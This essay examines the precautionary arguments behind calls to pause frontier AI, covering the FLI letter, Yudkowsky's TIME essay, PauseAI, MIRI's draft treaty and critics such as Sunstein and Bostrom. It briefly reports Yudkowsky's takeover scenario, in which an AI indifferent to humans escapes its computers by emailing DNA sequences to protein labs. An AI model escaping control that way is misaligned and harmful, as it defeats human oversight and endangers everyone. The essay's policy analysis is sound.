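# Precautionary reasoning in calls to pause or halt frontier AI development

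## What is precautionary reasoning, and why does irreversibility matter to it?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. That month Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had written about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt. PauseAI, a campaign group that began later in 2023, has pressed for a halt through protests and lobbying.

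All three calls concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They focus on the training run, the computation that produces a model. A pause is a halt with an intended end, either a date or an exit condition that must be met before work resumes. A moratorium is a halt that governments impose, for a fixed or indefinite time. Nobody has proved that the next training run will end in disaster, so the calls depend on precautionary reasoning, the idea that a threat of grave harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved that the harm will occur.

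### The precautionary principle and its parts

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that developed in environmental policy. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, date its first major appearance in a treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version to control pollutants. The text that lawyers and philosophers quote most is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

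That rule is modest because it removes an excuse for inaction without creating a duty to act. Turner and Hartzell note the odd result that someone who takes no precautions still complies, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason. The term "cost-effective" also lets people reject a measure as too expensive.

In January 1998, 32 treaty negotiators, scholars, scientists and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. Their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It places the burden of proof on the "proponent of an activity, rather than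 the public". Anyone applying the principle must also consider the full range of alternatives, "including no action". The participants complained that new products got the benefit of the doubt under risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, and that victims had to prove the damage afterwards.

Applied to AI, the Rio Declaration would let a regulator restrict a training run without waiting for proof of danger. The Wingspread Statement would go much further by requiring the laboratory to show that the run was safe, so the run could not start if nobody knew how to show that.

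The philosopher Neil Manson divides precautionary rules into three parts, and Turner and Hartzell adopt his analysis. Each rule has a damage condition (how bad the possible harm must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence of the harm there must be) and a remedy (what must follow once both conditions hold). The Rio Declaration has a fairly demanding damage condition, serious or irreversible damage, and a weak remedy. The Wingspread Statement's damage condition is any harm to health or the environment, and its remedy is an unspecified "precautionary" measure.

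The damage condition is seldom the problem with AI, since human extinction would satisfy any version of it. The knowledge condition is harder to set. If a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough, almost anything triggers the rule, including the precaution itself, which might also end in catastrophe. But Turner and Hartzell also argue that the more evidence a rule requires, the less it applies to the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

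In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They grant that scientists have no consensus on the probability of extinction, but think it is enough that experts generally agree the risk is above zero. Taken alone, that is a very weak knowledge condition, because few activities carry a risk of exactly zero. Their better evidence is a 2022 survey in which more than a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey is evidence of more than a bare possibility, but it records opinions about what could happen and doesn't measure the probability.

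A reader who accepts both conditions still has to choose a remedy. Turner and Hartzell separate four things that people call precautionary: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the damage while the activity goes on, and repairing it afterwards. A pause is a form of abstaining, while a safety test before release is a way to make harm less likely. Extinction cannot be repaired, which is one reason people who take that threat seriously are drawn to the more drastic remedies.

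### Expected value and maximin

The usual alternative to precaution is expected-value reasoning. For each option, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. This method requires probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reserves "risk" for cases where probabilities are available, "uncertainty" for cases where the outcomes are known but their probabilities are missing or imprecise, and "ignorance" for cases where even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Supporters of precaution usually have uncertainty or ignorance in mind.

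Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and it doesn't require probabilities. In the encyclopedia's example, one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while another yields 15 and 5. Under maximin, the chooser takes the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. That choice gives up 8 points in the first scenario to gain 1 in the second, which would look absurd if the first scenario had a probability of 99 percent.

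The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, therefore confines maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable worst outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Extinction satisfies the third condition, and there is a good case that the first is met too. The second is much more doubtful for AI, because many people care about the possible gains, which include new medicines and faster science. It also assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, but one laboratory's decision to stop guarantees very little if another carries on. The two sides mostly disagree about the fourth condition, whether the threat is realistic.

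### Why irreversibility favours waiting

Maximin does not account for learning, yet the case for a pause is usually that people will know more later. In the classic economic treatment of this point, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the decision to develop a natural area. Fisher (1997) later restated their result in a simple form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

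There are two periods. A tract of land can be developed now or left alone, and development cannot be undone. The future benefits of each use are uncertain today, but everyone will know them at the start of the second period. An owner who develops now has no second decision to make. An owner who waits sees the news first and then chooses. Write K for the second-period benefit of keeping the land wild, D for the benefit of having it developed, and E for an average weighted by probability. The value of being able to choose after the news is:

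option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

The first term is the average result of learning the facts and then choosing the better use. The second is the result of choosing today whichever use looks better on average. The first can never be smaller than the second, so option value is never negative. Fisher stresses that this does not depend on risk aversion, so an owner who cares only about averages has the same reason to wait.

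The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may hold valuable genetic material. An owner who waits to find out gets 140 by clearing the forest, whether or not the material is there. Preserving it yields 320 if the material is there and 60 if it isn't. If the two cases are equally likely, a promise to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting and then choosing is worth 230, because the owner preserves in the good case and clears in the bad one. Clearing the forest today is therefore the right choice only if it is worth more than 230, whereas a conventional analysis would use a threshold of 190.

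The result requires uncertainty, irreversibility and learning. Without learning, option value is zero and delay gains nothing. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher's model assumes information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. A forest, for example, can be surveyed while it stands. This assumption matters a great deal for AI because it is less obvious that researchers can find out how a more powerful system behaves without building it.

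Economists who have modelled AI adoption reach different answers depending on how they assume society learns about the risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes, and find that adoption should be gradual. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that regulators learn about harms from real-world use, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow both kinds of learning, with a technology that cannot be scaled back. They find that regulators should cap how fast the technology grows and adjust the cap as evidence comes in, because holding back now preserves the option of halting later.

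Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. The OECD chapter points out that the costs of precaution can be irreversible too, as when a government spends money on controlling global warming and cannot get it back. The precautionary argument about AI gets its force from a narrower kind of irreversibility, in which people can neither undo a harm nor learn from it afterwards. Extinction is the extreme case. Most of the harms that AI has done so far, such as fraud or data breaches, are not of this kind.

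### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how these pieces fit together. The numbers are invented and carry no information about the real size of the risk.

Suppose that a planned AI system would cause a disaster with probability p, at a cost of L. Pausing first costs c, mainly in delayed benefits. If the danger exists, the pause has a chance q of revealing it, and in that case nobody builds. Building now has an expected loss of p × L. Pausing has an expected loss of c, plus p × (1 − q) × L for the dangers that the pause fails to reveal. Subtract one from the other, and pausing beats building now when:

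p × q × L > c

| Case | p | q | L | c | p × q × L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster cannot be stopped | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10 | 25 | Pause |
| Harm can be stopped early | 0.05 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | Build now |
| Pause teaches little | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | Build now |

In the first case, building now has an expected loss of 50 and pausing has one of 35, so the pause is worthwhile even though a disaster is unlikely and the pause misses half of the dangers. The second case differs only in that someone can step in before the harm runs its course, and this makes building now the better choice. In the third, the stakes are back at 1,000, but the pause has only a one in ten chance of revealing the danger. With the other numbers as in the first row, that chance, q, has to exceed 0.2 for pausing to have the lower expected loss. Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore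 depends a good deal on what researchers would do with the time.

On the numbers in the first row, with p = 0.05, pausing is the better choice even though builders who skip the pause come through unharmed nineteen times out of twenty. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 letter now "seems premature", since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and further scaling has taught people a great deal. What people learned from scaling is real evidence about how learning happens, but the absence of harm is weaker evidence, because it would be likely even if pausing had been the better choice.

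The formula leaves out, among other things, the danger during the pause itself. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes this danger in a model of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without necessarily stopping it. In the model, an extra month of pause is worth m × A − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard from running existing systems during the wait. If research yields no safety knowledge, m is zero and the pause only adds exposure to existing systems. Gan's main scenario covers an 18-month period of very fast progress. In it, a month's pause with the usual share of computing power going to safety research is worth most at the start and does more harm than good from about month 16, because by then the existing systems are dangerous and little hazard remains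 ahead for new knowledge to reduce. The inputs are the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

Rivals are a bigger omission. If a competitor builds the same dangerous system during the pause, the party that paused incurs c and may suffer L anyway, unless the competitor acts on what the pause reveals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader with a follower six months behind, and finds that the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That figure is weak evidence because the paper calibrates its model to a 12-month catch-up time.

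Nobody knows how to estimate p. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt before anyone builds AI that far exceeds human ability, treats this uncertainty as a reason to act early. It argues that governments should set conservative limits now rather than risk overshooting, because the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. This applies the precautionary principle where the expected-value calculation lacks an input. A sceptic can reply that, given the same uncertainty, p may be tiny. If p could be anything from one in a thousand to one in two, then p × q × L in the first row of the table could be anything from 0.5 to 250, which could be well below or well above the pause's cost of 10.

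## How do the letter, the essay and PauseAI argue for stopping?

The three calls treat the unknown probability of disaster differently. The letter gives no estimate and makes the laboratories responsible for showing that their systems are safe. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is the likely outcome. PauseAI argues that a significant chance of disaster is reason enough to stop.

### The letter: confidence before building

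The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) asks all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The letter says the pause should be public, verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories cannot arrange one quickly. Other AI research could continue.

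The argument has four premises, the last of which is implicit:

1. AI that competes with humans at general tasks could do profound harm, from floods of propaganda to the loss of control of civilisation.
2. Laboratories are racing to build ever more powerful systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control.
3. Developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. That confidence needs good grounds, and it must be greater when the potential effects are larger.
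4. Nobody has such confidence about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The laboratories should therefore stop, and use the time to write shared safety protocols under the eye of independent experts.

The third premise shifts the burden of proof. A company can normally train whatever it likes until someone shows that the result is harmful, but under this rule ignorance is itself a reason to stop. The letter never mentions the precautionary principle, yet the rule is closer to the Wingspread Statement than to the Rio Declaration. It improves on Wingspread by requiring more evidence when the stakes are higher, so a modest system would need less assurance. The signatories don't explain how to measure the stakes or the confidence. Requiring "positive" effects is also demanding, because a developer who could show that a model was unlikely to cause a disaster would still have to predict that its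 overall effects on society would be good.

The letter calls for protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. A footnote claims ample legal precedent and cites the OECD's AI principles, which only require that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". A regulator could approve a system with a small known risk under the OECD's wording, but the letter's standard would rule it out if there were reasonable doubt about its safety.

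It is unclear when the pause should end. Six months is a minimum, and the confidence rule has no expiry date, so anyone who accepts the rule should still oppose new training after six months if the protocols aren't ready. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, concedes that the institute's wider list of reforms, which includes new regulators and liability for harm, will take longer than six months. The institute hopes the pause will help build political will for them. Six months seems more like a way to get started than an estimate of how long the work would take.

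Irreversibility is a small part of the letter's argument. It appears in one of four rhetorical questions, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", and the letter does not explain why people could not regain control later. Societies could respond to some of the other harms it lists, such as propaganda and the automation of jobs, after they appeared, so the case for pausing to prevent those harms is weaker, and ordinary regulation might be enough.

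The signatories also point out that society has paused dangerous technologies before. Their examples are human cloning, changes to human DNA that pass to descendants, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which gives germs new abilities. The Future of Life Institute adds the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. Scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because of possible safety hazards. At Asilomar, leading scientists and government experts prohibited some experiments and wrote rules for conducting others. The institute credits the conference with the "huge progress in biotechnology" that followed.

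Asilomar is the best match for the letter's proposal because the halt ended in rules and a return to work, whereas objections to cloning and eugenics are largely moral and better safety evidence would not remove them. But by the institute's own account, the Asilomar scientists halted their own experiments. The letter calls for rival companies to stop together, and the institute believes these companies would like to stop but feel competitive pressure to continue. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers can pause and resume their work, but weaker evidence that competing companies would.

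### Yudkowsky: one attempt, and a likely failure

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter. Writing in TIME on 29 March 2023, he called a six-month halt better than nothing but said that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. His own argument goes like this:

1. If anyone builds AI much smarter than humans under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies.
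2. People could survive building such a system in principle, but only with careful preparation and new scientific insights, which could easily take 30 years or more.
3. Nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds are, and a laboratory might cross one without noticing.
4. If the first critical attempt fails, nobody will be left to learn from it.
5. The laboratories have no adequate plan.

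From these he concludes that all large training runs should stop everywhere.

He supports the first premise by sketching how things would go wrong. Nobody knows how to make an AI system care about people, and a system that doesn't care would use the world's matter for its own ends. Humans would lose any conflict with it, much as a ten-year-old would lose to a top chess program. It could also escape its computers, for instance by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. The sketch explains how everyone might die, but it is much weaker evidence that they probably would, because it doesn't show how likely an AI system is to end up indifferent to people, or how likely it is that nobody would notice in time.

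A reader who accepts the first premise hardly needs a precautionary principle, because ordinary expected-value reasoning weighs heavily against building something that will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky says he is not talking about a "remote chance", so critics who accuse him of inflating a tiny probability have misunderstood his argument, though they can still dispute his forecast.

The essay also argues from uncertainty about thresholds. If nobody knows where they are, developers can't plan to stop just short of one, so any safe limit has to leave a wide margin. Yudkowsky also argues from ignorance of what AI systems are. Researchers can't read their inner workings well enough to tell whether one is self-aware, and he thinks that people who are unsure about something so basic don't know what they are doing and should stop. Both this argument and his comparison with civil engineering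 are precautionary and don't depend on his forecast. He writes that if regulators held AI to the standards for a bridge that carries a few thousand cars, they would shut down the whole field tomorrow.

The fourth premise introduces irreversibility, which is far more important to Yudkowsky's argument than to the letter's. Engineers and scientists usually learn from failures, but he argues that people couldn't learn from one that caused their extinction. This is also why he considers a six-month pause too short, since he expects people to learn very little in that time compared with what they need to know.

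His remedy has several parts:

- New large training runs stop worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.
- The owners of large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, shut them down.
- Governments set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower it over the years as training methods become more efficient.
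- Countries track every GPU sold, and make agreements that keep the banned work from moving abroad.
- If a country outside the agreement builds a cluster, the members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

Yudkowsky later clarified that the nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the other side. The essay states no condition for ending the halt, but its second premise implies one, since the halt would lose its purpose once scientists knew how to build superhuman AI without killing everyone.

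Yudkowsky's enforcement plan depends on his forecast of extinction much more than his call for a halt does. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent can still favour a halt, because the loss would be permanent. It is less clear that this person should support bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, since the strike would reduce one small chance of catastrophe by creating another. Yudkowsky's much higher estimate makes the strike much easier to justify.

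### PauseAI: a significant chance is enough

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk to human existence. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the letter inspired the group's name.

PauseAI is the only one of the three to invoke the precautionary principle by name. In its *Communication Strategy*, the group tells campaigners to "emphasize uncertainty". They should say that there is a "significant chance" of things going wrong soon, that this is enough to act on, and that people should err on the side of caution. They shouldn't claim that AI will take over, or that human-level AI will arrive within a certain number of years, because nobody can predict the future. Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone will die is the kind of claim PauseAI tells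 campaigners to avoid.

So the knowledge condition is a significant chance, which is less than Yudkowsky's forecast but more than a bare possibility. PauseAI's *FAQ* cites surveys to show that this condition is met. AI safety researchers put the probability of a very bad outcome between 2 and 97 percent, with an average of 30 percent. Among AI researchers in general, the mean is about 14 percent and the median is 5 percent. The group acknowledges that selection may bias both figures, since people who fear AI tend to go into safety research and people who expect it to do good tend to build it. It then asks readers to imagine a test flight in a new aeroplane that its engineers think has a 14 percent chance of crashing, which few people would board.

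The plane comparison works best as a point about consent, since everyone is exposed to the risks of AI whether they chose to be or not. It is weaker as a point about probability. Half of the researchers surveyed gave 5 percent or less, and the mean is almost three times the median, which suggests that a minority of very worried researchers raise the average. Most people would also refuse a flight with a 5 percent chance of crashing, but they would be giving up only one flight, whereas a long pause would delay whatever good the technology might do.

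PauseAI doesn't think that current models threaten human existence, and expects that most of the next ones won't either. It wants to stop now because it believes continued progress will eventually produce a model that does, and nobody knows whether that is months or decades away. It deliberately proposes limits far below the level it fears. Its central worry is extinction, which is irreversible, but its published case emphasizes the impossibility of learning from failure much less than Yudkowsky does.

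PauseAI (2024), in the October version of its proposal, calls for a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve the release of AI systems, and also any training run above a certain size, for example one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Countries would forbid the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone could guarantee their safety. A system would count as more powerful if it met any one of three tests:

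- more than 10^12 parameters
- more than 10^25 FLOP of training computation, where FLOP counts the arithmetic operations
- capabilities that people expect to exceed GPT-4's

Narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in images, would be exempt. Inspectors would look for secret training runs by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers.

PauseAI (2025) revised the plan in February 2025. It kept the two numerical limits but replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with a score of 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. It also gave up on ordinary diplomacy, which it considered too slow, and asked for a new treaty process that no single country could veto. In a version dated April 2026, PauseAI (2026) proposed that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the release of even a safe superhuman system.

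PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes halting the chip supply chain as a second route if diplomacy fails. Nvidia designs almost all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. If any one of these companies stopped, the industry would have to stop too. A single government with enough leverage over one of them could in theory bring this about without a treaty.

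PauseAI has varied its condition for ending a pause. It has asked for a pause until people can prove that frontier AI is safe, until someone can guarantee its safety, and, in its charter of March 2026, until "binding international safety standards are in place". Governments could agree on binding standards within a few years without proof that frontier AI is safe, and such proof might never come. In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI says that researchers might never solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and that it might even be unsolvable. In that case, the group says, nobody should ever train such systems.

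That makes the pause potentially permanent, although PauseAI (2026) says in the charter that it isn't asking for AI development to stop for good. The two positions are compatible if less powerful AI continues to develop. The burden of proof is on the builders, so the halt would continue for as long as they failed to meet it, even if nobody showed that alignment was unsolvable.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two leaders of the group, da Rui and Fournes, describe the pause as "an instrument, not our end goal". They would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared, but they think a movement needs one clear demand and cannot unite behind a hedged list of policies.

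| | Future of Life Institute letter | Yudkowsky in TIME | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs and GPU clusters | Training of general AI above set limits |
| For how long | At least six months | Indefinitely | Until the exit condition is met |
| Exit condition | Unclear: the date, or protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | None stated | Guaranteed safety and democratic control (2024 version) |
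| Role of uncertainty | Lack of confidence is a reason not to build | Nobody knows where the thresholds are, but disaster is likely | A significant chance of disaster is enough |
| Role of irreversibility | Small: one question about losing control | Central: no second attempt | Extinction is the main fear, with little said about learning |

### Later versions: a consensus and a treaty

The Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably"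 and the public strongly supports it. The statement has collected more than 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as the 2023 letter.

This drops the six-month date and keeps the burden of proof. Stuart Russell, who signed both documents, denies that it is a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes him calling it a proposal to "require adequate safety measures" for a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. The demand for public buy-in is about consent, because even a perfectly safe superintelligence would not meet it if the public didn't want one. The same concern lay behind the letter's complaint about "unelected tech leaders" and PauseAI's insistence on democratic control.

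The target is also narrower than in 2023. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence* that the prohibition would not restrict ordinary AI, and that people who think superintelligence is many years off should expect the prohibition to have little effect until then. This makes the statement easier to sign, but the prohibition would be harder to apply because someone would have to decide which training runs might produce a superintelligence. If Yudkowsky is right about the thresholds, nobody can do this reliably.

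A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty that addresses this problem by setting limits well below the likely danger. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs above 10^22. The upper limit is a tenth of PauseAI's, and developers had already exceeded it many times. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using existing models. Anyone whose chips exceeded the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

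MIRI's researchers also want to restrict research into better training methods, because these methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. They cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. At that rate of progress, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 15 months. The ceiling that Yudkowsky wants to lower over time would have to drop by two thirds every year to offset this progress. The draft would therefore restrict what scientists may study, which the researchers admit is "normally a bad idea".

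The plan still allows force, but under more conditions than the 2023 essay did. Members could respond to a suspected superintelligence project with sanctions and visa bans. They could use narrow cyber or military attacks in an emergency or after other measures had failed. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice.

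The argument for the treaty is more precautionary than Yudkowsky's. The treaty's drafters share his pessimism about alignment, but they base their case on a 10 percent chance of extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts. They point out that governments impose strict safeguards on the nuclear industry against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Readers who think humanity will probably be fine can therefore support the proposal too.

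The drafters expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, and unlike Yudkowsky in 2023 they suggest when it might end. Their conditions include a field of alignment research with a "years-long track record" of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The track record may be the most awkward condition, because the drafters themselves expect far harder alignment problems to appear only in advanced systems, when humanity could not recover from a failure. Researchers would have to earn their record on weaker systems, and someone would have to judge whether the same methods would work on the first superintelligence. A long halt could make that judgment better informed, but someone would still have to make it before the first critical attempt.

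## How well do the arguments survive their critics?

### Stopping has victims too

All three calls treat stopping as the cautious option. Twenty years earlier, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong forms of the precautionary principle cannot identify a cautious option. He calls such a principle "literally paralyzing" because strict regulation, inaction and everything in between all create some risk. A pause could also do harm, for instance by delaying new medicines, so under the Wingspread Statement its supporters would have to prove it safe before it began. Sunstein thinks people overlook the risks of precaution because they mind losses more than forgone gains and tend to look at one danger at a time. He does not object to spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster.

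The letter's signatories demand confidence about the effects of building AI but not about the effects of stopping, which is a serious problem for their argument. A precautionary rule triggered only by a threat of extinction does better. Delayed medicines don't count under this rule, so it favours stopping unless stopping could also lead to extinction. It could, because advanced AI might have prevented some other catastrophe. Regulators would then have to compare two risks of extinction, which is hard but doesn't make a decision impossible.

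Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risk of human extinction, quantifies the harm of waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, everyone has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

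(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent, still more than twice the 14 percent mean estimate that PauseAI cites.

Few people who want a pause want it to last forever, so Bostrom's second model is more relevant. It lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Suppose that the risk is 20 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. A year's wait then lowers the risk by about two percentage points. Meanwhile about 2.5 percent of the population dies, though a fifth of those people would have died in the launch anyway, so the net loss is also about 2 percent. The two effects almost cancel, and the best wait is only about eight months. The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these:

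| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In these figures, a year of life a thousand years from now counts as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, the best wait, given a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait falls back to zero. A model this sensitive can't settle when to launch, but it shows that waiting has a large downside even when the risk is high.

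Supporters of a pause usually reply that it is reversible, unlike extinction. The policy is reversible, but the deaths that occur during it are permanent. At 170,000 deaths a day, a six-month delay in ending disease and ageing would mean up to 31 million deaths. Extinction is still worse in kind because it also prevents all future generations from existing and leaves nobody to learn from the mistake.

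Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. He notes that his 2003 paper, which counted them, showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He also says that the new analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this disclaimer too convenient. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that many living people care about future generations, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

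The dispute depends mostly on how much future people matter. Someone who gives them much weight has a strong reason to delay superintelligence, provided that waiting makes its launch safer, but someone who cares only about people alive today, and expects superintelligence to give them centuries of life, should accept a high risk rather than wait.

### Is the danger too speculative?

In mid-2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the risks that AI poses today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) quotes the editorial's complaint about "fearmongering narratives", along with a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "purely hypothetical". These remarks have a good argument behind them. If imagining a disaster were enough to stop the work, anyone could stop it by imagining one. Writers at Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University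 of Texas, make a milder version of the point. They doubt that AI meets the knowledge condition, because experts disagree so strongly about its future.

Disagreement among experts is a poor reason for confidence, because someone who doesn't know what will happen can't rule out disaster. The blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that things will be fine because nobody knows what will happen.

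Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, adds that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely disregard it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the figure at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the human species.

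Price argues convincingly against dismissing the danger, but a halt needs a further argument. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, where doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one. A false alarm there usually leads to little more than some tests, whereas one about AI could mean years of delay, so regulators need more evidence for a halt than for an investigation. Requiring developers to meet his aviation standard before building would also amount to a ban, since nobody can measure the risk from a new AI system to one part in 10 million.

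Kate Vredenburgh shows in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that how much evidence a halt requires depends on whether the regulator judges each development decision separately or all of them together. Each decision to build a slightly better system adds very little risk, so a regulator who takes the decisions one at a time may never have grounds to stop. The precautionary principle might even favour building, because each system brings real benefits. A regulator who considers the whole series could find that a halt is justified.

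Suppose that developers plan 100 models, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the regulator forbids any model whose risk exceeds 1 percent. Every model would be allowed, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5 percent.

The knowledge condition should therefore require evidence about the whole path of development, and regulators should decide in advance how much total risk they will accept. PauseAI already judges the series of models as a whole, since it expects most of the next models to be harmless and wants to stop them anyway. Vredenburgh doubts that the principle itself determines which scope to use. She expects politicians to choose a short horizon, as they have with climate change, and so never to reach the point of a ban.

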